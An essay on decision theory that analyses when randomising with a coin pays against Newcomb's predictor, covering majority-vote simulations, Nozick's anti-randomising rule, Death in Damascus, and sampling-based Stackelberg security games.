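Cooper and colleagues show that the same trouble can arise with a single simulation. In their example, the chooser can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor puts $3 in the box that its simulation didn't take, or in either box at random if the simulation took neither. With independent coins, the best policy is to choose a box at random. The real chooser then finds the $3 half the time and makes 50 cents on average. This is also the only policy that a causal reasoner would endorse.

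If the simulated coin always lands the same way as the real one, anyone who pays for a box finds it empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But someone following causal decision theory (CDT) can't settle on that policy, because if they expect to take neither box, they will think each has an even chance of holding $3, and paying $1 for one will seem worthwhile. Cooper and colleagues conclude that their method of reconciling CDT with the best policy needs independent randomisation.

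### How small a risk rules out randomising

A chooser will rarely be certain that the predictor can't foresee the coin. Suppose it does so with probability f, and otherwise fills the opaque box with probability q(p) under its usual rule. The expected payoff is

f × pM + (1 − f) × Mq(p) + K(1 − p),

and its slope is

fM + (1 − f)M × q′(p) − K,

where q′(p) is the slope of q. Under most rules, including every majority vote, a higher p never makes the predictor less likely to fill the box, so q′(p) is never negative. If fM is greater than K, the slope is then positive everywhere, and the best policy is always to take one box. With the usual prizes this happens once f exceeds

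K/M = 0.001.

The result also holds for rules under which q jumps. Raising any p to 1 gives up K(1 − p) from the transparent box on average. In the opaque box, it gains an average of fM(1 − p) from the coins the predictor foresees and loses nothing from the others. So a one-in-a-thousand risk that the predictor foresees the coin is enough to rule out randomising, even if the predictor otherwise runs a million simulations.

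Smaller risks also reduce the gain from randomising. When the predictor would always fill the box for someone certain to one-box, the chooser should value the sure thousand at only K − fM, which is $500 if f is 0.05%. Against three simulations, the best lapse probability then falls from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the gain falls from eight cents to two. The most anyone could gain against any number of simulations falls from $500 to $250.

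### "Cheating Omega"

A predictor that reads p but can't foresee the coin is the easiest to exploit. In the forum post *Cheating Omega*, a superintelligence called Omega that has never been wrong offers the narrator the two boxes. The narrator has resolved to flip a quantum coin twice using an app, then take both boxes after two tails and one box otherwise. Omega can't know how the flips will land, but it can see that one-boxing is three times as likely as two-boxing, so it predicts one-boxing and fills the box. Three of the four equally likely results are worth $1,000,000 and the fourth is worth $1,001,000, for an average of $1,000,250.

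The gain over always one-boxing rises toward $500 as the narrator moves p closer to 1/2. As the number of simulations grows, the gain under a majority vote approaches the same limit, because a very large sample reveals p almost exactly.

The post goes on to consider a less reliable Omega that sometimes reverses its forecast by chance, like the careless assistant who misfills the boxes. The two flips are worth $250 more than always one-boxing at any level of reliability:

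| Chance that Omega keeps its forecast | Two flips | Always one-boxing | Always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $990,250 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 50.1% | $501,250 | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% | $500,250 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The bottom right figure in the post should be $501,000, not $500,500, because a two-boxer keeps the whole $1,000 on top of an even chance of the million. The error matters a little because it makes a coin weighted close to 1/2 look about as good as two-boxing against a predictor with no skill, when two-boxing is nearly $500 better. Randomising near 1/2 is the best choice only if Omega keeps its forecast more than 50.025% of the time.

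### Objections to the trick

Several readers objected that the real Newcomb's problem doesn't allow this. One cited Nozick's rule that the opaque box is empty for anyone who randomises. The poster replied that the post started from a common version of the puzzle without that rule, and agreed that a chooser should take one box if the rule applies.

Another reader suggested that Omega could demand a higher probability and fill the box only for someone certain to one-box. A third objected that nobody is certain to do anything, since you might die before deciding, and the poster added that the best response to an impossible demand is to take both boxes. The first reader then lowered the requirement to 99.95%, which nearly removes the advantage of randomising. A chooser who stays just above that level still gains, but by less than 50 cents on average, because they collect the thousand less than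 once in 2,000 games. A stricter cut-off would shrink the gain further but not eliminate it.

Someone also proposed that Omega remove a share of the money equal to the probability of two-boxing. The poster agreed that this would make one-boxing best, but called it "altering The Deal", under which Omega may only fill the box or leave it empty.

A more ingenious proposal was to entangle the box with the quantum coins, so that it would hold the million if at least one coin landed heads and blank paper of the same weight if both landed tails. The poster doubted that Omega could do this without access to the coins, and argued that if the box's contents depend on the choice, the puzzle becomes a simple exchange. The chooser would receive the same amount as if Omega had foreseen the coins.

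One reader doubted that choosing a probability makes sense. If there is a 50% chance that you will adopt a policy of one-boxing 80% of the time and a 50% chance that you will adopt one of 90%, your overall probability is already 85%, and you can't change it. Another reader gave the best reply, that the probability is relative to what Omega knows. It is the chance of one-boxing as judged by someone who knows everything about your brain and surroundings except the source of the randomness. On this account, you can still deliberate about which policy to adopt, as you can about any other choice that someone else could predict.

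The most persistent objector thought the trick denies the premise, because Omega can by definition predict what you will do, even if you try to randomise by rolling dice. In reply, the poster distinguished two games. In Game A, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, so every possible result of a quantum flip happens in some branch of reality. Omega foresees all the branches, but it has to fill the box or leave it empty before they divide, so the box can't match the choice in every branch. Omega can at most be right in the majority of them. In Game B, the predictor isn't omniscient but predicts much better than chance, and the chooser has a device whose output it can't foresee. The poster thought Game B was more relevant to real agents.

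If the puzzle stipulates that Omega foresees every coin flip, flipping a coin won't help. But the poster also argued that no physical predictor could foresee a quantum flip, since the many-worlds interpretation makes the same observable predictions as its rivals. This is a good argument against the kind of predictor Neal has in mind.

By the calculation above, the narrator should flip the coins only if they are more than 99.9% sure that Omega can't foresee the flips. If they think there is a 1% chance that it can, the plan is worth $2,250 less than always one-boxing. Omega is a superintelligence that has never been wrong, and its perfect record is some evidence that it can foresee coins, if earlier choosers have flipped them too.

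At the end of *Cheating Omega*, Omega reveals that it makes its forecasts by flipping a quantum coin and destroys the universe whenever it is wrong. The narrator decides to ignore the branches in which nobody survives. In the remaining branches the forecast always matches the choice, so two flips are worth only $750,250 on average, the same as if Omega had foreseen them, and the narrator takes one box.

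### Why a sharp cut-off leaves no best probability

If the predictor reads p exactly and fills the box only when p is above 1/2, the expected payoff for any such p is M + K(1 − p). This is $1,000,490 at p = 0.51 and $1,000,499 at p = 0.501. For any p above 1/2, the value halfway between it and 1/2 is better, but at 1/2 itself the box is empty and the expected payoff drops to $500. So there is no best p, although the chooser can bring the expected payoff as close to $1,000,500 as they like.

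The outcome depends on how the predictor treats a tie. If it fills the box when p is exactly 1/2, a fair coin is the best policy and has an expected value of $1,000,500. Neal's suggestion for judging forecasts when an observer can see p doesn't determine how the predictor should treat a tie, because it counts either forecast as correct at 1/2.

The difficulty disappears if the predictor reads p with some error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is about how precisely 2,500 simulations would measure a p near 1/2. A chooser with p = 0.51 is then only one standard deviation above the cut-off, so the predictor would leave the box empty about 16% of the time. This would cost the chooser nearly $159,000 on average, in exchange for an expected gain of $490 from sometimes taking both boxes. The chooser now has a best p, about 0.546, with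 an expected payoff of about $1,000,452, only about $48 below the unreachable limit.

### Causal reasoning about jumps

Cooper and colleagues show that jumps can also defeat causal reasoning even when a best policy exists. In their example, an agent receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if there was any chance that the agent would drink it. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. An agent who drinks with probability p has an expected payoff of −100p, so the best policy is never to drink.

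A causal agent can't settle on this policy. If they expect never to drink, they can infer that the wine is safe. If they are the real agent, drinking it would gain them 1. If they are part of the predictor's forecast, nothing they do makes a difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So they have some reason to drink and no reason to abstain.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can fix this. On a reasonable theory, as they define it, the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of themselves that might exist, and treats their own act as making the same act by that copy more likely. The agent also gives no credence to situations that have no chance of arising. An agent who chooses p as a policy for every copy avoids this difficulty and picks p = 0.

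The cut-off at 1/2 causes a milder version of the problem. Unless p is exactly 1/2, a small change in p does not affect the forecast. By the method that Cooper and colleagues use for smooth rules, a causal chooser should therefore always take both boxes, for $1,000. Against a vote of 1,001 simulations, the chooser should, by the same method, take one box 57% of the time, because one vote still has a small chance of being decisive.

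It would not help to suppose that a chooser inside the predictor's mind sets the forecast directly, as though a single act were their whole policy. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser with an even chance of being in that position would think that, if they are, one-boxing fills the box for certain. The causal advantage of one-boxing would then be $499,500 at every p, so they would always one-box and miss the extra $500. Cooper and colleagues reject this approach too, because in another of their examples it rules out the best policy.

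### Seeing the probability or seeing the action

In Newcomb's problem, the chooser does better if the predictor learns the probability p than if it learns how the coin will land. This isn't true in every game. In the investment game that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Alice refuses to lend to Bob's robot if she can pay to see only its probability of cooperating, because Bob would set that probability too low.

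Now suppose that for $2,000 Alice can find out what the robot will do this time. Bob gains nothing from a robot that randomises, because Alice will lend if she sees that it is about to cooperate and refuse if she sees that it is about to cheat. Kovařík and colleagues show that this game has an equilibrium that is better for both players than no loan at all. Their payoffs imply that Alice inspects the robot 80% of the time and lends without inspecting the other 20%, while Bob sends a robot that cheats 2% of the time. Alice makes $17,600 on average and Bob makes $20,000.

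So Bob, unlike Newcomb's chooser, would be glad to have a coin whose outcome Alice can foresee, because she lends only when she expects to profit, and he suffers if he can't convince her that she will.

Learning only the probability can still help Alice if she has a safer option. In another version of the game, she can arrange her business so that the robot has less to steal. Under that arrangement, she and Bob make $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, and she loses only $25,000 if it cheats. Bob can no longer lower the robot's probability of cooperating to 5/6 (about 83%), because Alice would switch to the safer arrangement below about 88%, which is worse for him. With an inspection fee of $2,000, Alice makes about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200 in one equilibrium. The safer option limits how far Bob can lower the probability, roughly as a higher cut-off limits Newcomb's chooser.

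### Death in Damascus

An unpredictable coin is far more valuable in a related puzzle, Death in Damascus. In the version in the forum post *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, you are in Damascus when Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You value your life at $1,000, and you will die if you and Death are in the same city. Death predicted your decision yesterday, is never wrong, and must go where he predicted you would be.

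If Death foresees everything, you might as well stay and save the $1 travel cost. If he can't foresee a fair coin, letting it decide gives you an even chance of survival, which is worth $500 minus an average of 50 cents for travel. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) counts Death in Damascus among the problems in which EDT, unlike CDT, recommends the action that maximises utility.

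CDT seems to undervalue the coin. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a causal decision theorist called Carl, who keeps changing his mind because he expects to find Death in whichever city he leans towards. He settles on a 50.05% probability of staying, which makes the two cities look equally good. Someone then offers him a truly random coin for $1. Carl thinks that either city already gives him about an even chance of survival, so the coin seems worthless. Yet he also believes that Death is a perfect predictor and that he is doomed without the coin. The philosopher Arif Ahmed used a similar case against CDT in 2014. The blog post *Dicing with death* objects that CDT still seems to advise against paying for the coin, even though it cuts the chance of death from about 1 to 1/2.

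In Death in Damascus, you live only if Death wrongly predicts where you will be, so you use the coin to be as unpredictable as possible. In Newcomb's problem, you want the predictor to expect one-boxing and would gladly be predictable if that were the only way to get the million, so the coin only adds a chance of the extra thousand.

This is why Death in Damascus has a best probability even if Death reads p exactly and goes to the likelier city. A traveller who chooses one city with probability 75% survives a quarter of the time, and one who uses a fair coin survives half the time. The traveller's chance of survival doesn't jump at p = 1/2, even though Death's destination switches there. A fair coin that Death can't foresee lets the traveller survive half the time whether Death reads p, runs one simulation or follows the majority of 101.

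The traveller can also tolerate much more risk that the predictor will foresee the coin. If Death does so with probability f, a coin that costs $1 is worth buying as long as

500 × (1 − f) > 1.50,

or f is below 99.7%. In Newcomb's problem, even a free coin isn't worth tossing once f exceeds 0.1%.

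## Prediction rules that remove the gain from randomising

In Newcomb's problem, a coin flip the predictor can't foresee helps only if the predictor will still fill the opaque box for someone who sometimes takes both. A different prediction rule can remove this gain. In an endnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick specifies that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to randomise consciously, for example by flipping a coin or by letting the choice depend on whether the next object you see is blue.

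### Nozick's endnote

Under this rule, someone who randomises never gets the $1,000,000. They get K(1 − p) on average, less than the $1,000 they would get by always taking both boxes. Always taking one box still pays $1,000,000, so nobody who knows the rule has a reason to randomise.

One reason for the rule is that it preserves the original dilemma. Nozick wanted readers to decide between two arguments that both look sound, and tossing a coin lets them avoid deciding. The rule may also protect the predictor's record. Nobody can reliably predict a fair coin toss, but few people will toss a coin if they expect the box to be empty when they do.

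Neal calls the restriction unmotivated, since people commonly randomise in games, and compares it to a ban on using logarithms. The comparison is a little unfair, because tossing a coin, unlike using logarithms, makes a person harder to predict. But the endnote changes the best choice only where tossing a coin would otherwise help, such as against a predictor that goes by the majority of three simulations.

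The rule also makes the predictor less accurate. Suppose someone one-boxes 99.98% of the time, as the best policy against three simulations requires. If an empty box means that the predictor expected two-boxing, the forecast for this person is wrong 99.98% of the time. The empty box is really a penalty for randomising, and the post *Cheating Omega* asks whether Omega should impose it despite the loss of accuracy. In the comments, the poster adds that a less accurate record would make future choosers more likely to two-box. The record would suffer only if people kept randomising despite the penalty.

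It is also unclear who counts as randomising. Aaronson's chooser counts the letters in a childhood memory and takes one box because the total is odd. This seems to qualify under Nozick's wording, since it is much like waiting for a blue object. But every accurate simulation of this person counts the same letters and takes one box, so a predictor that followed the endnote would leave the box empty for someone it knew would take only one box.

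### Filling the box with probability p

Under Aaronson's gentler alternative, a predictor that expects you to one-box with probability p fills the opaque box with probability p, using its own independent source of chance. *Dude, it's like you read my mind* shows that the expected payoff is then the same linear function of p as against a single simulation, so always one-boxing is best. Neal notes that this preserves the point of the puzzle, since EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0.

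This rule also makes the predictor less accurate. The forecast matches the choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 1/2 for a fair coin. For someone who one-boxes 75% of the time, it is 62.5%, whereas a predictor that always predicted the likelier choice would be right 75% of the time. But a predictor using this rule is never wrong about a settled chooser, and it doesn't need to distinguish deliberate randomising from any other kind.

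A predictor can apply the rule without working out p. It can run several simulations and follow one chosen at random, or fill the box with probability equal to the share of simulations that one-box. Either way, the fill probability q equals p.

### Other ways to count the votes

A predictor might also keep the vote but change the number of one-boxing simulations it requires, its *quota*. For three error-free simulations, the possibilities are:

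| The predictor fills the box if | Fill probability q | Best p | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| one simulation, picked at random, one-boxes | p | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| all three one-box | p³ | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| at least two one-box | 3p² − 2p³ | 0.9998 | $1,000,000.08 |
| at least one one-boxes | 1 − (1 − p)³ | 0.982 | $1,000,012.17 |

Requiring unanimity strongly discourages randomising. One simulation that takes both boxes is now enough to leave the opaque box empty, so a small chance of two-boxing costs the chooser about three times as much as it would against a single simulation. Someone who took both boxes once in 6,000 times would lose about $500 on average and gain 17 cents. No mixture does better than always one-boxing. With n simulations q is pⁿ, which is never more than p, so the expected payoff is at most Mp + K(1 − p), which can't exceed M.

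With enough error-free simulations, the unanimity rule has nearly the same effect as the rule in Nozick's endnote, but the predictor doesn't have to know whether the chooser randomised consciously. If the predictor runs 1,001 simulations, someone who takes both boxes just 1% of the time will find the million about 4 times in 100,000.

The most generous rule, which requires only one one-boxing simulation, invites much more randomising. The box is empty only if all three simulated choosers lapse. The payoff is therefore highest when

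3(1 − p)² = K/M,

which gives a lapse probability of about 1 in 55. The chooser collects $18.26 on average from the transparent box and loses $6.09 to empty opaque ones. With 101 simulations, the best policy is to take both boxes 89% of the time, for an expected payoff of $1,000,882. The predictor then nearly always fills the box for someone who usually takes both, so its forecasts are wrong about 89% of the time. As the number of simulations grows, the expected payoff approaches $1,001,000, the most that anyone can win.

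### Why any quota short of unanimity leaves a gain

Suppose the predictor runs n error-free simulations and fills the box only if at least k of them one-box, where k is less than n. At least n − k + 1 simulations must then two-box for the box to be empty. This number is always at least two, and it rises as k falls.

Let x be the chooser's lapse probability. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of simulated choosers, and each pair lapses together with probability x². The chance of an empty box is therefore at most n(n − 1)x²/2, and the chooser's gain over always one-boxing is at least

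Kx − M × n(n − 1)x²/2.

This is positive whenever x is above zero but below

2K/(n(n − 1)M).

So some amount of randomising beats always one-boxing, whatever the quota, the number of simulations or the prizes. With three simulations the bound is 1 in 3,000, which is also the break-even point under majority rule. With eleven it is 1 in 55,000.

The same result appears in the slope of q. A simulation is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the others one-box, so

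dq/dp = n × C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k).

At p = 1 the last factor is zero unless k = n. Under unanimity it is 1, and the slope is n.

The proof requires only that a single dissenting simulation can't change the forecast, so it also covers more elaborate rules, such as ones that give some simulations extra votes, as long as no simulation has a veto. But the gain can be small. If the predictor requires ten of eleven simulations to one-box, the best lapse probability is about 1 in 110,000 and the gain is less than half a cent, which a predictor could reasonably ignore.

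### What unanimity costs when simulations err

With error-free simulations, a settled one-boxer gets the million under every rule in the table, so unanimity costs them nothing. That changes once each simulation has some chance e of giving the wrong choice. If e is 5%, all three simulations of a settled one-boxer get the choice right with probability

0.95³ = 85.7%.

With eleven simulations this falls to 0.95¹¹, or 56.9%. A majority rule with eleven simulations would give the same person the million 99.9994% of the time. Under unanimity, extra simulations make the predictor worse at recognising one-boxers, because a single mistaken simulation is enough to withhold the million.

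With 135 or more simulations, the box would be empty so often that even a chooser who knew all this should always take both boxes. Someone who always takes only that box would expect $983 or less, while someone who always takes both would expect at least $1,000.

Intermediate quotas give a range of compromises. For eleven simulations:

| One-boxing simulations required | Best lapse probability without errors | Gain from randomising without errors | Settled one-boxers who find the million when e = 5% |
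|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | $358 | nearly 100% |
| 6 (majority) | 5.4% | $45 | 99.9994% |
| 7 | 2.7% | $21 | 99.989% |
| 9 | 0.14% | $0.95 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 0.0009% | $0.005 | 89.8% |
| 11 (unanimity) | 0 | 0 | 56.9% |

The rule in the first row works poorly for two-boxers, despite its attractive result in the last column. When e is 5%, at least one of eleven simulations of a settled two-boxer mistakenly one-boxes 43% of the time, and the two-boxer would then find the million.

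A predictor must therefore trade off accuracy on steady choosers against resistance to randomisers. If the simulations err independently and equally often, following the majority predicts steady choosers more accurately than any other rule, averaged over one-boxers and two-boxers.

A stricter rule can cost one-boxers little, though, because the simulations' errors already discourage randomising. At e = 5%, a chooser facing a majority of eleven can gain about $1.30 over always one-boxing by two-boxing 0.6% of the time. If the predictor raises the quota from six to seven, always one-boxing becomes the best policy. This lowers a settled one-boxer's chance of the million by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, which costs them $106 on average. With three simulations, 5% errors already make randomising worse than always one-boxing under majority rule, so requiring unanimity would only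 deny the million to more one-boxers.

Following one randomly chosen simulation is also better than unanimity for this purpose. The predictor then rewards a settled one-boxer 95% of the time when e is 5%, however many simulations it runs, and always one-boxing remains the best policy. But the predictor loses the extra accuracy it could get from the other simulations.

Mixing the two methods avoids most of that loss. Suppose the predictor normally follows the majority but once in 500 games follows a single simulation at random. With e at 5%, each percentage point of two-boxing then lowers the fill probability by at least

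0.9/500 = 0.0018 percentage points.

This is more than a thousandth of a point, the level at which lapses stop being profitable, so the chooser should always one-box. Someone who always one-boxes against eleven simulations still finds the million 99.989% of the time. The method works just as well with 1,001 simulations, where a chooser could otherwise gain more than $400 by randomising. With that many simulations, the method costs someone who always one-boxes about $100 on average.

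Running more simulations makes a predictor easier to exploit under majority rule, but it can also let the predictor set a high quota without many mistakes. With 1,001 simulations and 5% errors, about 951 simulations of a settled one-boxer take one box, give or take seven. A quota of 901 would almost never deny this person the million. A randomiser would have to meet the same quota, which requires a one-boxing probability p of at least about 0.944, so they could gain at most $56.

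### Games in which the other side sees only a sample

Game theorists have studied a similar problem, the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy, which may be randomised, and a follower observes it and responds. For example, airport police might place checkpoints at random, while an attacker watches for several days before choosing a target. The attacker sees where the checkpoints were on those days but not the probabilities used to place them, much as Newcomb's predictor sees several simulated choices but not p.

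*Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two targets. When unprotected, the first target is worth 1 to the attacker and the second is worth 0.99. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The defender can protect only one target at a time and protects the first with probability x.

If the attacker makes one observation, they attack whichever target they saw unprotected. The defender's expected loss is

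0.99x² + (1 − x)²,

which is at least 0.497. If the attacker makes two observations, the defender can lower the loss to about 0.47 by protecting the first target 61% of the time. Nearly half the time, the attacker then sees each target protected once, concludes that they are equally well guarded, and attacks the first because it is worth slightly more. That is the target the defender protects more often. So the defender benefits when the attacker gathers more information, just as Newcomb's chooser does when the predictor runs three simulations instead of one.

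The resemblance weakens as the sample grows. An attacker who knew x exactly would bring the defender's loss back up to 0.497, so the defender's advantage in this example depends on the attacker not knowing x. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser's expected winnings rise towards $1,000,500 as the majority vote reveals p more accurately, provided that the predictor still can't foresee the coin.

General results confirm that a leader can gain less from a follower's reliance on sampling as the number of samples grows. For zero-sum security games, *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) compares a defender who plans for an attacker with k observations to one who plans for a perfectly informed attacker. If the defender has m patrols that can each protect up to d targets, the first defender's advantage is at most of the order of √(ln(mdk)/k).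 This bound can fail when the game isn't zero-sum. But for a much wider class of games, *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) proves that a leader whose follower has N observations can beat the ideal payoff under perfect observation by at most a constant times 1/√N.

Newcomb's problem fits this wider class if we give the predictor a point for every correct forecast. A predictor that knew p would then predict one-boxing whenever p was above 1/2, and would be indifferent at exactly 1/2. The chooser's best commitment is therefore a fair coin, provided the predictor fills the box when indifferent. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that for almost all payoffs, the leader's best commitment is either a pure choice or an unstable mixture, meaning that the follower has an equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. In Newcomb's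 problem, the predictor's other reply is to leave the box empty, which costs the chooser the million.

Muthukumar and Sahai use a simple game to illustrate how this fragility lowers the payoff under sampling. A leader plays one of two actions with probability p, and gets p if the follower thinks that p is at most 1/2 but −p otherwise. With perfect observation, p = 1/2 earns 1/2. If the follower instead estimates p from an odd number of observations, it judges p to be above 1/2 half the time, and the leader's average payoff is zero, no matter how many observations there are. With 101 observations, the leader can get about 0.38 by lowering p to 0.4. The chooser in Newcomb's problem also stays away from the cut-off, using p = 0.70 against 101 simulations and 0.57 against 1,001.

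In simulated security games with payoffs between −100 and 100, An and colleagues found that a defender lost more by underestimating the number of observations the attacker made than by overestimating it. Planning for five observations when the attacker made ten lost the defender 21.7 points compared with the best plan, while planning for ten when the attacker made five lost 8.2. In Newcomb's problem, overestimating the number of simulations is the worse error, because it leads the chooser to set p too close to the cut-off.

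### A predictor with something at stake

The analogy with these games fails in a more basic way because Newcomb's predictor has no payoff of its own. An attacker's own interests limit how long a defender can fool them. In the two-target example, an attacker who sees each target protected once expects to gain only 0.39 from the first target. If they worked out the defender's plan, they would attack the second and expect 0.60. They could also ignore their observations and attack the first target 49.7% of the time, which guarantees an average gain of 0.497 whatever the defender does.

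Newcomb's predictor has no similar constraint. It loses nothing when a randomiser collects an extra thousand, and it gains nothing by requiring unanimity instead of a majority. A chooser therefore can't deduce the rule from the predictor's interests, so the puzzle has to specify it.

In a comment on *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, Aaronson suggests a version in which the predictor does have something at stake. The predictor scores 1 for giving a one-boxer the million or a two-boxer only the thousand, and 0 otherwise. It learns each person's type from a signal that is wrong with some fixed probability. Aaronson argues that the share of two-boxers in the population will settle at an equilibrium, and leaves the calculation as an exercise.

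Suppose the signal is wrong 5% of the time. If fewer than 5% of people two-box, most of those who look like two-boxers are really misread one-boxers. The predictor scores best by filling every box, so two-boxing pays more and becomes commoner. If the share is between 5% and 95%, the predictor does better to trust its signal. One-boxing then pays far more, and two-boxing becomes rarer. A population that starts out mostly one-boxing therefore settles at 5% two-boxers. (Everyone taking both boxes and finding the opaque one empty is another equilibrium.)

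At 5%, the predictor scores equally well whether or not it fills the box for people who look like two-boxers. For both choices to pay the same, it must leave the box empty for a fraction y of them such that

0.9 × y × M = K,

or y = 1/900. One-boxers and two-boxers then both average $999,944. If the predictor always trusted its signal, one-boxers would average only $950,000.
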